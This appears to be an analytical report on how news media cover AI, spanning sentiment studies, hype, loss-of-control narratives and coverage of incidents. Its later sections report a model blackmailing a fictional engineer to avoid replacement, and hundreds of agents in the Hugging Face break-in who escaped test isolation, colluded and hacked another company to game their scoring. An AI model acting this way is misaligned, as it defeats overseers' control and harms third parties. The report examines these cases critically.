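The *Journal* supplied almost half of the articles. Without it, costs would lead 46% to 34%, so the overall result depends on how much business journalism the sample contains.

The drawbacks mentioned were mostly mundane. Just over half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, 27% raised concerns about power and regulation, and 25% raised bias or inequality. Only 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or runaway AI, and a handful mentioned extinction. Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment than hype. For example, the *New York Times* called IBM's Watson, which had once won a television quiz, "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". Journalists who wrote like this were cautious because they doubted AI's abilities, not because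 they feared it would be too powerful to control.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news websites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They used frame semantics to analyse the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

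Frame semantics is a theory of word meaning, and its frames are much narrower than Entman's. Each frame is a simple situation with set roles, which a word calls to mind. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" calls up the frame *Warning*, with the artists as the speaker and the use of such images as the topic. A program trained on FrameNet, a dictionary of these frames, found 420,155 instances of them in the sentences. This method shows what kind of situation a sentence describes and what part AI plays in it, which a sentiment score does not.

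The later period had nearly eight times as many frames as the earlier one, so raw counts rose for every kind of danger. The table's last column corrects for this by comparing each frame's share of all frames.

| Frame | Occurrences before | Occurrences after | Share after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 3.0 |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 1.9 |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | 1.4 |
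| Killing | 45 | 430 | 1.3 |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 0.9 |
| Predicament | 98 | 452 | 0.6 |

Words about warning and risk grew as a share of the coverage, but the changes for *Killing* and *Catastrophe* are small enough to be chance. *Predicament* is the only danger frame whose share clearly fell, and the researchers could not explain why. The word "problem" triggered this frame in 82% of cases, and AI filled one of its roles in only 13%, so the fall doesn't mean that journalists saw fewer problems with AI.

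Two annotators also read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, 200 from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the earlier sentences, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. The other sentences were neutral or described AI as helping against a danger. Part of the increase came from specific abuses, such as sophisticated email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% and 16% of the sentences to 28% and 30.5%.

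Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that the coverage became more cautious and "even alarmist". The evidence supports "more cautious" better than "alarmist". A *Warning* frame shows that a journalist wrote about a warning, and there were many real ones in the months after ChatGPT's release, including an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Accurate reports of that letter would raise the count as much as exaggerated ones. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the later articles also mentioned AI a third more often, which gave each one more chances to contain such a frame. The share of danger frames among all frames avoids this problem, and it rose from 1.76% to 2.19%.

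For most readers, the growth in volume probably mattered more than the change in tone. The websites' average output rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles a month to 842, although the paper's abstract gives the rise as tenfold. About 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, both before and after the release, but the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. Someone who browsed the news at random would therefore have come across the subject far more often, even though it was no more common among stories about AI.

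The *Wall Street Journal* shows the same effect over a longer period. It was the most favourable of the three dailies in 2021 and 2022, yet *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the share of all the newspaper's articles that dealt with AI risks rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Most of this roughly 25-fold increase came after 2022, and it could have happened without any single story becoming more frightening.

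The kind of outlet matters as well. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription newspapers and Vicsek and colleagues studied only those, so their samples have no outlets in common. The samples also cover mostly different dates. Regional newspapers may have changed more than national ones. An index of anxiety in 1,682 AI headlines from ten American and European newspapers rose by 61% in the regional papers after ChatGPT's release and fell by 7% in the national ones. The prestigious papers that researchers study most often may therefore not represent the rest. In a study of three leading newspapers, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães and Smit also found more criticism and less hype than they had expected.

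### Differences between countries

*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (Ittefaq and colleagues, 2025) compared newspapers from 12 countries between 2010 and 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the study covered 38,787 articles, of which 66% were neutral, 21% negative and 13% positive. These scores are for headlines, according to *The guarded engagement loop* (Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref, 2026). About 24% of coverage in newspapers from the Global North, the richer industrial countries, was negative. Newspapers in the Global South wrote more about innovation and less about ethics and privacy.

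A commercial study of 2025 coverage found a much more positive tone. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that the media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 500 outlets and rated 57% of the coverage as positive. The world's press is unlikely to have gone from 13% positive to 57% in two years, and much of the gap is probably due to a difference in measurement. A study of headlines will find less enthusiasm than a study of how whole articles frame AI, because an article with a neutral headline such as "University opens AI laboratory" may describe only benefits. Both studies also end before the surge of extinction coverage in September 2026.

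Mota's comparison of six newspapers from the Global North with six from the Global South supports the regional contrast. The Southern papers placed more hope in AI, especially as a way to reduce their countries' dependence on foreign technology. Across the sample, coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of disinformation, elections and regulation.

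In Chile, Bucchi and colleagues found a shift from concern to optimism. Before 2023, two of the three biggest topics in the Chilean digital press were new laws against AI's risks and the replacement of workers, and coverage of both contained many words associated with fear. Afterwards, medical advances and unquestioned progress moved into the top three, and the articles about progress had the highest proportion of words associated with trust of any topic in either period. But the optimism was less complete than the paper's title suggests, because the biggest topic of the later period was uncertainty about generative AI, which included bans on ChatGPT and many words associated with sadness and anger.

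Their study also shows how easily software misclassifies emotion. The study counted words from a list that links each word to feelings such as fear or joy. Articles about medical advances scored fairly high on anger and disgust, probably because they named degenerative diseases. A story about a promising treatment for Alzheimer's can therefore be wrongly classified as negative about AI.

### How much of the alarm is about AI?

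An American newspaper's gloomy coverage of AI may reflect worry about AI or a gloomy tone on most topics. Piper and Pearman tried to separate these explanations by comparing 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 others, 1,000 from each of four regions. The comparison articles turned up in the same keyword search, but AI was not one of their central topics. All 12,924 articles appeared between January 2022 and 9 September 2024, so the study doesn't cover 2025 or 2026.

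Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated each article as positive, neutral or negative. Piper and Pearman then estimated the probability of a negative rating, allowing for differences between the models and between question wordings.

| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

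North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from the other regions, but North American articles about other subjects were even more negative. Someone who compares the *Washington Post* with *China Daily* will therefore conclude that Americans are alarmed about AI, even though AI stories are relatively cheerful by the standards of North American news.

Piper and Pearman also asked the models for the moral of each story. They called a moral cautionary if its keywords included terms such as "risk", "safety", "privacy" or "accountability". Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from elsewhere. About two thirds of this gap was associated with a more negative tone. When the researchers adjusted for tone, in effect comparing equally negative or positive articles, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.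 The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out.

An alarmed article is therefore weak evidence of special concern about AI unless one knows how the same newspaper covers other subjects. A collection of frightening American headlines about AI does not show that journalists single AI out, because a similar collection about crime or the economy might be more frightening.

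The adjustment can also remove too much. An editor who thinks AI is dangerous might commission a negative article for that reason. Adjusting for tone removes that editor's concern along with the general gloom, so the remaining 5.0 points don't measure how much of the caution is specific to AI. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. The comparison articles are the better evidence for a general habit of negativity, but they have a problem too. The published instructions ask the models how the story portrays AI, which doesn't make sense for an article about Air India. If the models received the same question about the comparison articles, it is unclear what the figure of 40.8% measures.

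The other regions are not a neutral baseline either. *China Daily* belongs to the Chinese state, and the *South China Morning Post* belonged during this period to Alibaba, which develops AI. Their low negativity may partly reflect what their owners prefer. A cautionary moral could also be mild, since the keywords used to identify one included "trust" and "transparency". Among the North American articles, those about politics, law, media and entertainment were the most negative, while those about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive.

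### What sensational stories look like

In 2022, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a checklist called *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They had noticed that many articles misled readers in similar ways, so they analysed more than 50 from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat and listed the recurring errors.

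| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with people | Attributing agency to AI; images of humanoid robots; comparing AI with human intelligence; comparing it with human skills |
| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; comparisons with electricity or the industrial revolution; unjustified predictions; false claims about progress; misreported studies; grand terms for ordinary operations |
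| Self-interested sources | Treating company staff and a tool's developers as neutral; repeating publicity material |
| Neglected limitations | Not mentioning them; playing them down; presenting critics as mere sceptics; hiding human labour; giving accuracy figures without explanation; calling AI an inscrutable black box |

Kapoor and Narayanan did not draw a random sample, and they don't report how often each pitfall occurred. Their list is therefore useful for recognising exaggeration but not for measuring how common it is.

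Sensational framing often shows first in a headline's verbs. In December 2019, the *New York Times* published a feature about Bakpax, a program that marked schoolwork, headlined "The Machines Are Learning, and So Are the Students". The headline uses "learning" for both a statistical process and children's education. In June 2022, after a Google engineer declared a chatbot sentient, the *Washington Post* ran a column headlined "If Google's AI is truly alive — now what?" The "if" keeps the headline from being false, but readers still encounter the idea of a living machine before any evidence. Syharat and colleagues cite research showing that negative wording in headlines attracts more readers, which gives publishers a financial reason to choose darker verbs.

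Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines to study how alarmist language affects public perceptions of AI. They assume that public debate often shows more fear than AI's potential warrants, but counting alarming words can't establish this.

The most familiar complaint about AI coverage is that it uses pictures of robots. In September 2019, CNN used a picture of a robot arm shaking a human hand to illustrate a story about software that finds patterns in medical scans. Zhai and colleagues (2024) found that robots were the most common type of image in news articles collected by the website AI Topics, and that their use increased between 2015 and 2019.

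Researchers compared the pictures in six German newspapers' and magazines' coverage of AI in 2019 and in the year starting in November 2022. Robots fell from 16% to 7% of everything pictured, while people, usually those the article was about, stayed at about 45%. Only 8% of articles about generative AI pictured a robot. The researchers suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to imagine AI as a computer program. But the number of pictures more than quadrupled, so the number of robots rose from about 35 to 67, and nearly all of the later ones looked human. The sample contained no tabloids, whose pictures might be different.

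Journalists also give AI human qualities. Ryazanov and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the humanising sentences from before ChatGPT came from a popular type of story in which an image generator ages a celebrity, with lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70." After its release, reporters more often wrote that AI "said" something. The share of sentences that gave AI a human mental or communicative role fell from 3.2% to 2.3%, although the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. The method misses some humanising language because it does not count personal pronouns or human names for chatbots.

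Deciding what counts as humanising language is hard. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The annotator with a background in computer science tended to see ordinary technical language where the social scientist saw a claim about human-like abilities. "Machine learning" is an established term, and writing that a chatbot "said" something is often the shortest way to report its output. This language is misleading when a reader could draw a false conclusion from it, for example that the image generator has an opinion about the celebrity.

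Some stories leave out the conditions under which researchers tested a system. The CNN article with the robot arm was headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease", but the study it covered found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert quoted near the end of the article called this the study's real message, but a reader who stopped after the headline would have learned the opposite. Similarly, "90% accurate" means little unless the article says which cases the researchers used, and the figure may drop when a hospital's patients differ even slightly from those in the test.

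Journalists also repeat company claims as fact. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 19 problems in the *New York Times* feature on Bakpax. They say it relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and borrowed from the firm's publicity material. It played down the work of the teachers who developed and digitised the assignments, and it didn't mention how many earlier products had promised to revolutionise education. Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

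Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles citing only people with a stake in the product were mostly about benefits, compared with 46% of articles that also cited other people and 12% of those that cited no interested party. Sources may not cause the whole difference, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while a reporter investigating a scandal will look for critics. Journalists can also resist their sources' framing, as 38% of the *New York Times* articles that cited only interested parties still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

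### Hype about benefits and hype about dangers

Most of these examples exaggerate what AI can do for people, and the checklist mainly addresses that kind of hype. Vicsek and colleagues likewise define hype as grand positive expectations together with growing media attention. They borrow the term "doomsday hype" from the communication scholar Clea Bourne for coverage that combines very high expectations of AI's future abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe. They found little of it in 2021 and 2022 and believe it increased after ChatGPT's release.

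A sentiment score puts hype about AI's benefits and hype about its dangers at opposite ends of a scale, although both assume that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. Of the three dailies, the *Washington Post* had the most articles with spectacular promises and also the most statements about extreme harm. One columnist wrote that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Articles about AI's failures undermine both kinds of hype, but they also score as negative. This is another reason to be careful with the finding that coverage has become more negative, because the change could come from more stories about useless chatbots or more about unstoppable ones.

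A frightening prediction is hype only if it goes beyond the evidence, and the evidence about AI changes quickly. In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan objected to articles that described AI as acting without human supervision or implied that it might soon do so, and wrote that AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings. But in the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, an OpenAI model did act without supervision, and a reporter who said so would have been accurate. Their advice to hold developers responsible for their design choices still applies, because a reporter can describe what the model did and also ask who set up the test.

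## How do the media tell the story of AI escaping human control?

Journalists often report a loss of control as a story about a creation that turns against its makers. The story fits some events far better than others. Newspapers told it in 2017 about two Facebook chatbots that had only produced bad English, and in 2025 about a model that researchers had deliberately left with few options in a test. In July 2026, they told it about a break-in that AI agents had actually committed, and some early reports understated its scale.

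### The plot and its versions

The full story has four parts. First, someone builds a machine without fully understanding it. The machine then starts to act on its own. The people in charge ignore or misunderstand a warning sign. Finally, the story reaches a point of no return, after which nobody can stop the machine. Headlines usually have room only for the machine's act, and the point of no return tends to appear as a prediction.

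People told stories about losing control of their creations long before computers existed. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) traces the theme from the golem and Prometheus through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films. Scholars of science news commonly use three names for this plot, each for a version that blames someone different.

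| Frame | What happens | Who is to blame | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora's box | Someone releases a danger that nobody can put back | Whoever chose to open the box | Leave it shut |
| Runaway technology | Development gathers a momentum that nobody can stop | Nobody in particular | Adapt, or find a collective brake |
| Frankenstein's monster | A maker loses control of what he made | The maker, or in popular versions the monster | Hold the maker to account, or destroy the monster |

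In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein abandons his creature, which turns violent after people reject it, and Frankenstein bears much of the blame. Isaac Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex" refers only to the fear that machines will surpass and destroy their makers. A journalist who calls an AI system a Frankenstein's monster may therefore be blaming either the company that built it or the system itself.

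Writers also mix the frames. The open letter of March 2023 warned of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories to build digital minds that "not even their creators" could reliably control. The race fits the runaway frame, and the minds fit the Frankenstein frame. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) analyses this letter among 31 texts by prominent technology commentators. It compares the gloomier ones to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In the poem, the sorcerer comes home and breaks the spell, but warnings about AI usually include nobody who can step in and restore control.

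Frost and Carter used Matthew Nisbet's scheme for classifying science news, which puts all three versions of the story under one heading. A count based on the scheme therefore shows how often news stories warn of runaway science, but not whom they blame.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often the *New York Times* expressed the fear of losing control of AI. They searched more than three million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

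The workers' instructions defined loss of control as "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems" and gave science-fiction examples, "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". Skynet is the system that attacks humanity in *Terminator*, and *Ex Machina* is a film about a robot that escapes its inventor's house. A separate category covered a harmful "singularity" in which machines replace or kill people, so workers may have put some extinction stories there.

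Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present in a paragraph if at least one of the three workers ticked it. They chose this rule after checking the paragraphs that workers had flagged for a different concern, military uses of AI. Of the paragraphs with at least one vote, 81% expressed that concern. Requiring two votes removed every false alarm but lost 41% of the true cases. Because the researchers checked only paragraphs with at least one vote, they could not identify cases that all three workers had missed.

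By this measure, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. A steady rate of false alarms would not cause such a rise by itself. But the workers found only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the shares for the early years are based on a few articles. If the false-alarm rate matched the one for military uses, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine.

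Even as this fear grew, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the period. The newspaper's keywords linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before the fear rose, so interest in science fiction alone does not explain the rise. One of the study's examples of the fear is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Coverage of AI began to climb late that year, after a front-page story about a meeting of such scientists at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so some of the concern he later measured came from his own colleagues.

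To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose there too. In a sample of 100 posts, the program was correct on 80% of those it flagged. The rise on Reddit makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to the *Times*, but it cannot show whether readers got the fear from the news.

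### Science fiction in the British press

Horváthová studied British newspapers in the six months after ChatGPT's release. She searched a news database for articles about AI as an existential risk, which she took to include AI "taking control" and autonomous weapons. The search found 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Most mentioned the danger only in passing. She chose five articles for close reading, from the *Daily Mail*, the *Independent*, the *Guardian*, the *Times* and the Scottish *Herald*.

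The *Daily Mail* article comes closest to the full plot. The newspaper asked, "Are we creating a monster that will enslave rather than serve us?" This retells Frankenstein's story with "we" as the creator, which spreads the blame to everyone, including readers who had no part in building AI. The article also described how a chatbot had tricked "an unwitting human" into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Horváthová argues that such language makes the person look helpless and the machine look autonomous.

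Her most useful finding is that the articles explained very little. They typically quoted someone influential, such as Elon Musk or OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, warning of the risk of extinction, then moved on to jobs, disinformation or competition with China. Readers would have learned hardly anything about how people might lose control of AI or how anyone could tell whether it was happening.

Horváthová acknowledges that the articles did not mention science fiction very often, although the dissertation's title suggests otherwise. When they did, they used it for opposite purposes. The *Daily Mail* wrote that killer robots had gone from "sci-fi dystopia" to "battlefield reality", while the *Guardian* essay mentioned *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* in arguing that fear of an AI apocalypse was silly. Horváthová thinks both uses encourage readers to confuse fiction with what AI can do now.

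She also found that all the sources in the five articles were men from the global North, and that one of the few women mentioned was the victim of a misused photograph. The articles included hardly any experts from outside computer science, the AI industry and government. Four of the five included no questions about the motives of the people giving the warnings, many of whom had a financial interest in AI.

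Five articles are too few to show how common any of this was in the other 191. Horváthová concludes that the discourse is "fully captured by the Frankenstein Complex", but the *Guardian* piece rejected the threat and the *Times* piece argued that humans were still in control. She says openly that she is left-wing and opposes talk of distant catastrophes, and that her impression of the news prompted the study. Larger studies support a weaker version of her conclusion. Roe and Perkins, whom she cites, classed 37% of British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 under "impending danger", more than under any other narrative. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that news outlets often present AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

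### The chatbots that "invented a language"

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over a set of items. The chatbots first learned from transcripts of people negotiating, then practised on each other and earned points for good deals. They earned none for good grammar, and their English drifted into a shorthand that people could not follow.

In *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence*, Pacheco examined 17 English-language news stories about the experiment, nearly half of them American and about a third British. *The Atlantic* reported on it the day after the paper came out, but there was little further coverage for six weeks. Then nine of the 17 stories appeared within two days, on 31 July and 1 August. The headlines repeatedly used "shut down", along with "creepy", "kill", "take over" and "pulls plug". The London *Standard*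 included a picture from *Terminator*.

According to these headlines, the chatbots had acted on their own by inventing a language, and engineers had shut them down just before it was too late. In fact, nobody had been in danger, and nothing had escaped. According to Pacheco, the researchers stopped the experiment because they could no longer study how the programs negotiated, and because a chatbot that nobody understands is useless for bargaining with people. They restarted it with a rule that the programs had to use standard English.

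Pacheco found that about a third of the stories had a more sensational headline than their text justified. His main example is the BBC's "The 'creepy Facebook AI' story", though he praises the article itself for explaining both the experiment and the fuss about it. His reading of the headline is harsh, because the quotation marks and the word "story" suggest that the BBC was not endorsing the description. He also infers that outlets rushed to publish because the first alarming stories had drawn large audiences. The dates fit this explanation, but he has no readership figures.

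Pacheco's own account of the technology is imprecise. He calls the program a GPT, a kind of model that OpenAI introduced only in 2018, and writes that the chatbots "realized" that simpler English would help them. He thus personifies AI while criticising journalists for doing so, which shows how hard the habit is to avoid. Because he chose an episode that had attracted a lot of attention, his results also cannot show how often journalists report routine research as an escape.

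### The model that chose blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety report describing more troubling behavior by Claude Opus 4, in a scenario the company's researchers had set up. They gave the model the role of an assistant at a fictional company and let it read fictional emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described its successor as more capable and as sharing its values.

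TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both describe what the model did without mentioning that the engineer, the affair and the company were fictional. TechCrunch's wording in particular could make readers think that real engineers had tried to switch the model off and that it had resisted.

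Anthropic also reported that it had designed the scenario to leave only two choices, blackmail or acceptance. When the model had more options, it tended to prefer ethical ones, such as sending pleading emails to managers. The BBC mentioned the two-choice limit in the body of its article.

Even so, nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and it could have accepted its replacement. In June 2025, Anthropic published a follow-up that tested 16 models from several companies, and many of them also resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obviously staged scenario. An accurate headline would have included both the trap that researchers built and the model's harmful choice.

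### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had tried to isolate them from the internet.

Headlines about the Hugging Face breach ranged from plain to dramatic. The plainest was Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) explained in the business magazine *Fortune* that the models had done it "in order to cheat on an evaluation". A day later, *Fortune* ran Nolan's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Cluley (2026) quotes the most dramatic example, "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation", in *OpenAI's AI "goes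 rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*.

Several outlets attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI. A Reuters story, which FBC News republished as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), began by reporting that OpenAI said its agent "went rogue". The German broadcaster DW did the same in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), as did Scientific American in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. But OpenAI's statement does not contain the words "rogue", "escaped" or "breakout". It describes models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

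OpenAI's wording was also slanted. Its statement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which could make readers think OpenAI had come to the rescue. The company's account is therefore a poor standard for judging the headlines. A better one is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

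The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and set out to fool the program that would score them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined anyway. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the findings on the forum LessWrong.

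The effort was also pointless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answers, and that the extra check they were trying to get around did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

| Wording in early coverage | What the later reports found |
|---|---|
| "Rogue" | The agents went far beyond their task and knew it, but they were after a passing score |
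| "Escaped", "breakout" | They did get out of an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them, as a means of cheating and not to be free |
| "Secretly" | They tampered with records to fool the scoring program, but seldom seemed to aim at deceiving people |
| "An agent" | About 700 agents took part |

The finding on deception comes from the Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The last row runs against the usual complaint about sensationalism, because Reuters and *Scientific American* understated the number of agents. They described one, when hundreds had divided up the work and coordinated for days. "Rogue" was the most sensational word in the early reports, but the suggestion that there was only one agent was arguably the most misleading part.

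Experts disagreed about "rogue" because the word can mean two things. In Scientific American's second, more careful story, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security expert Alan Woodward rejected the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it if it meant behaviour that strayed far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant a machine with malicious goals of its own. METR's findings support Hobbhahn's view and contradict Cyber Daily's claim that the model was doing "exactly what it was designed to do". OpenAI had asked the agents to solve set tasks, which did not include hacking another company.

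The ignored warning sign turned out to be real, but early headlines could not have included it because OpenAI only revealed it in August. In late May, one of the company's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that sighting meant.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, the same day that agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network and staff began stopping the test runs. People lost control for a time but got it back. There was no point of no return, and the headline about humanity no longer being in control was wrong.

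Errors also passed into reference works. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) is an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", dates the hack to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure and more than a week after the attack. A researcher who counts incidents from the database would copy both the wrong date and the word "rogue".

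Other companies made similar disclosures in the following weeks. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide it. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. CNN wrote in a headline that a Meta model "hacked another company during testing", while the *Indian Express* called Google's case the "first known breakout by Google's AI". "Hacked" describes all of these incidents, but "breakout" is accurate only if the test was closed off, which Anthropic's tests were not.

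### Where is the company?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write about the ethics of computing, object to describing AI as escaping human control. As *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises their argument, an AI system consists of the people who build and run it as well as the software, and debates about AI risk can mistake those people's freedom for the machine's. A story about a rogue model would then leave out the company whose decisions it was describing.

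Garibay-Petersen and colleagues make a similar complaint about technology commentators, who they say describe "agency without responsibility". If the AI acts by itself, nobody has to answer for it, and citizens can only react. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals in two rounds, in 2021 and 2023, and found that they also had difficulty working out who is responsible for AI's effects, which was one of four recurring difficulties.

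Grammar can obscure much of the human responsibility for an incident. In OpenAI's first statement, "the models" identify weaknesses, gain access and search for secrets, but the protections that might have stopped them "were intentionally not enabled", with no mention of who made that choice. Elsewhere the statement does use "we" for the decision to run the test without the usual filters, so the concealment is only partial. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* hints at the problem with the verb "blamed", which invites readers to ask whether the company was shifting responsibility.

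The counterargument is that descriptions of the machines' conduct were literal. OpenAI concluded that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". A report that mentioned only OpenAI's settings would have left out the most important discovery, that hundreds of agents recognised a limit and crossed it together. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues partly based their case on evidence from 2023 and 2024 that AI models were far from becoming human-like agents. The events of 2026 have made much of that evidence outdated, but not their point about accountability.

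The 2017 story supports Johnson and Verdicchio almost completely. Engineers set the chatbots' goal, disliked the result and changed the rules, but headlines presented their decision as a narrow escape. The blackmail test and the Anthropic disclosures support both sides. In the test, researchers wrote the scenario, but the model chose to make the threat. In the disclosures, a human error gave the models access, but the models continued despite signs that the systems were real.

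In the Hugging Face incident, the agents acted independently, but OpenAI was still responsible. Stephen Casper of Harvard told *Scientific American* that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. Hobbhahn, who was willing to call the agents rogue, was equally firm about OpenAI's duty: "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it." The public knows more about the agents' conduct than about OpenAI's. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved and reasoned, but not whether the company's safeguards had been good enough.

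## Why is AI compared with nuclear weapons, and does the comparison hold?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons recur in coverage of AI risk, and people use them to make at least four different points: that AI could kill on the same scale, that rivals are racing to build it, that its inventors may come to regret it, and that governments could control it by treaty. The comparison is most useful as a reminder that hostile countries have managed to limit a dangerous technology, and least useful as a description of how AI would do harm. Two news stories that linked AI with nuclear catastrophe, one from 2023 and one from 2026, drew on real research, but several headlines misstated what the researchers had found.

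### The 22-word statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had recently left Google. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, also listed a constitutional lawyer, a former president of Estonia and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, but nobody from Meta.

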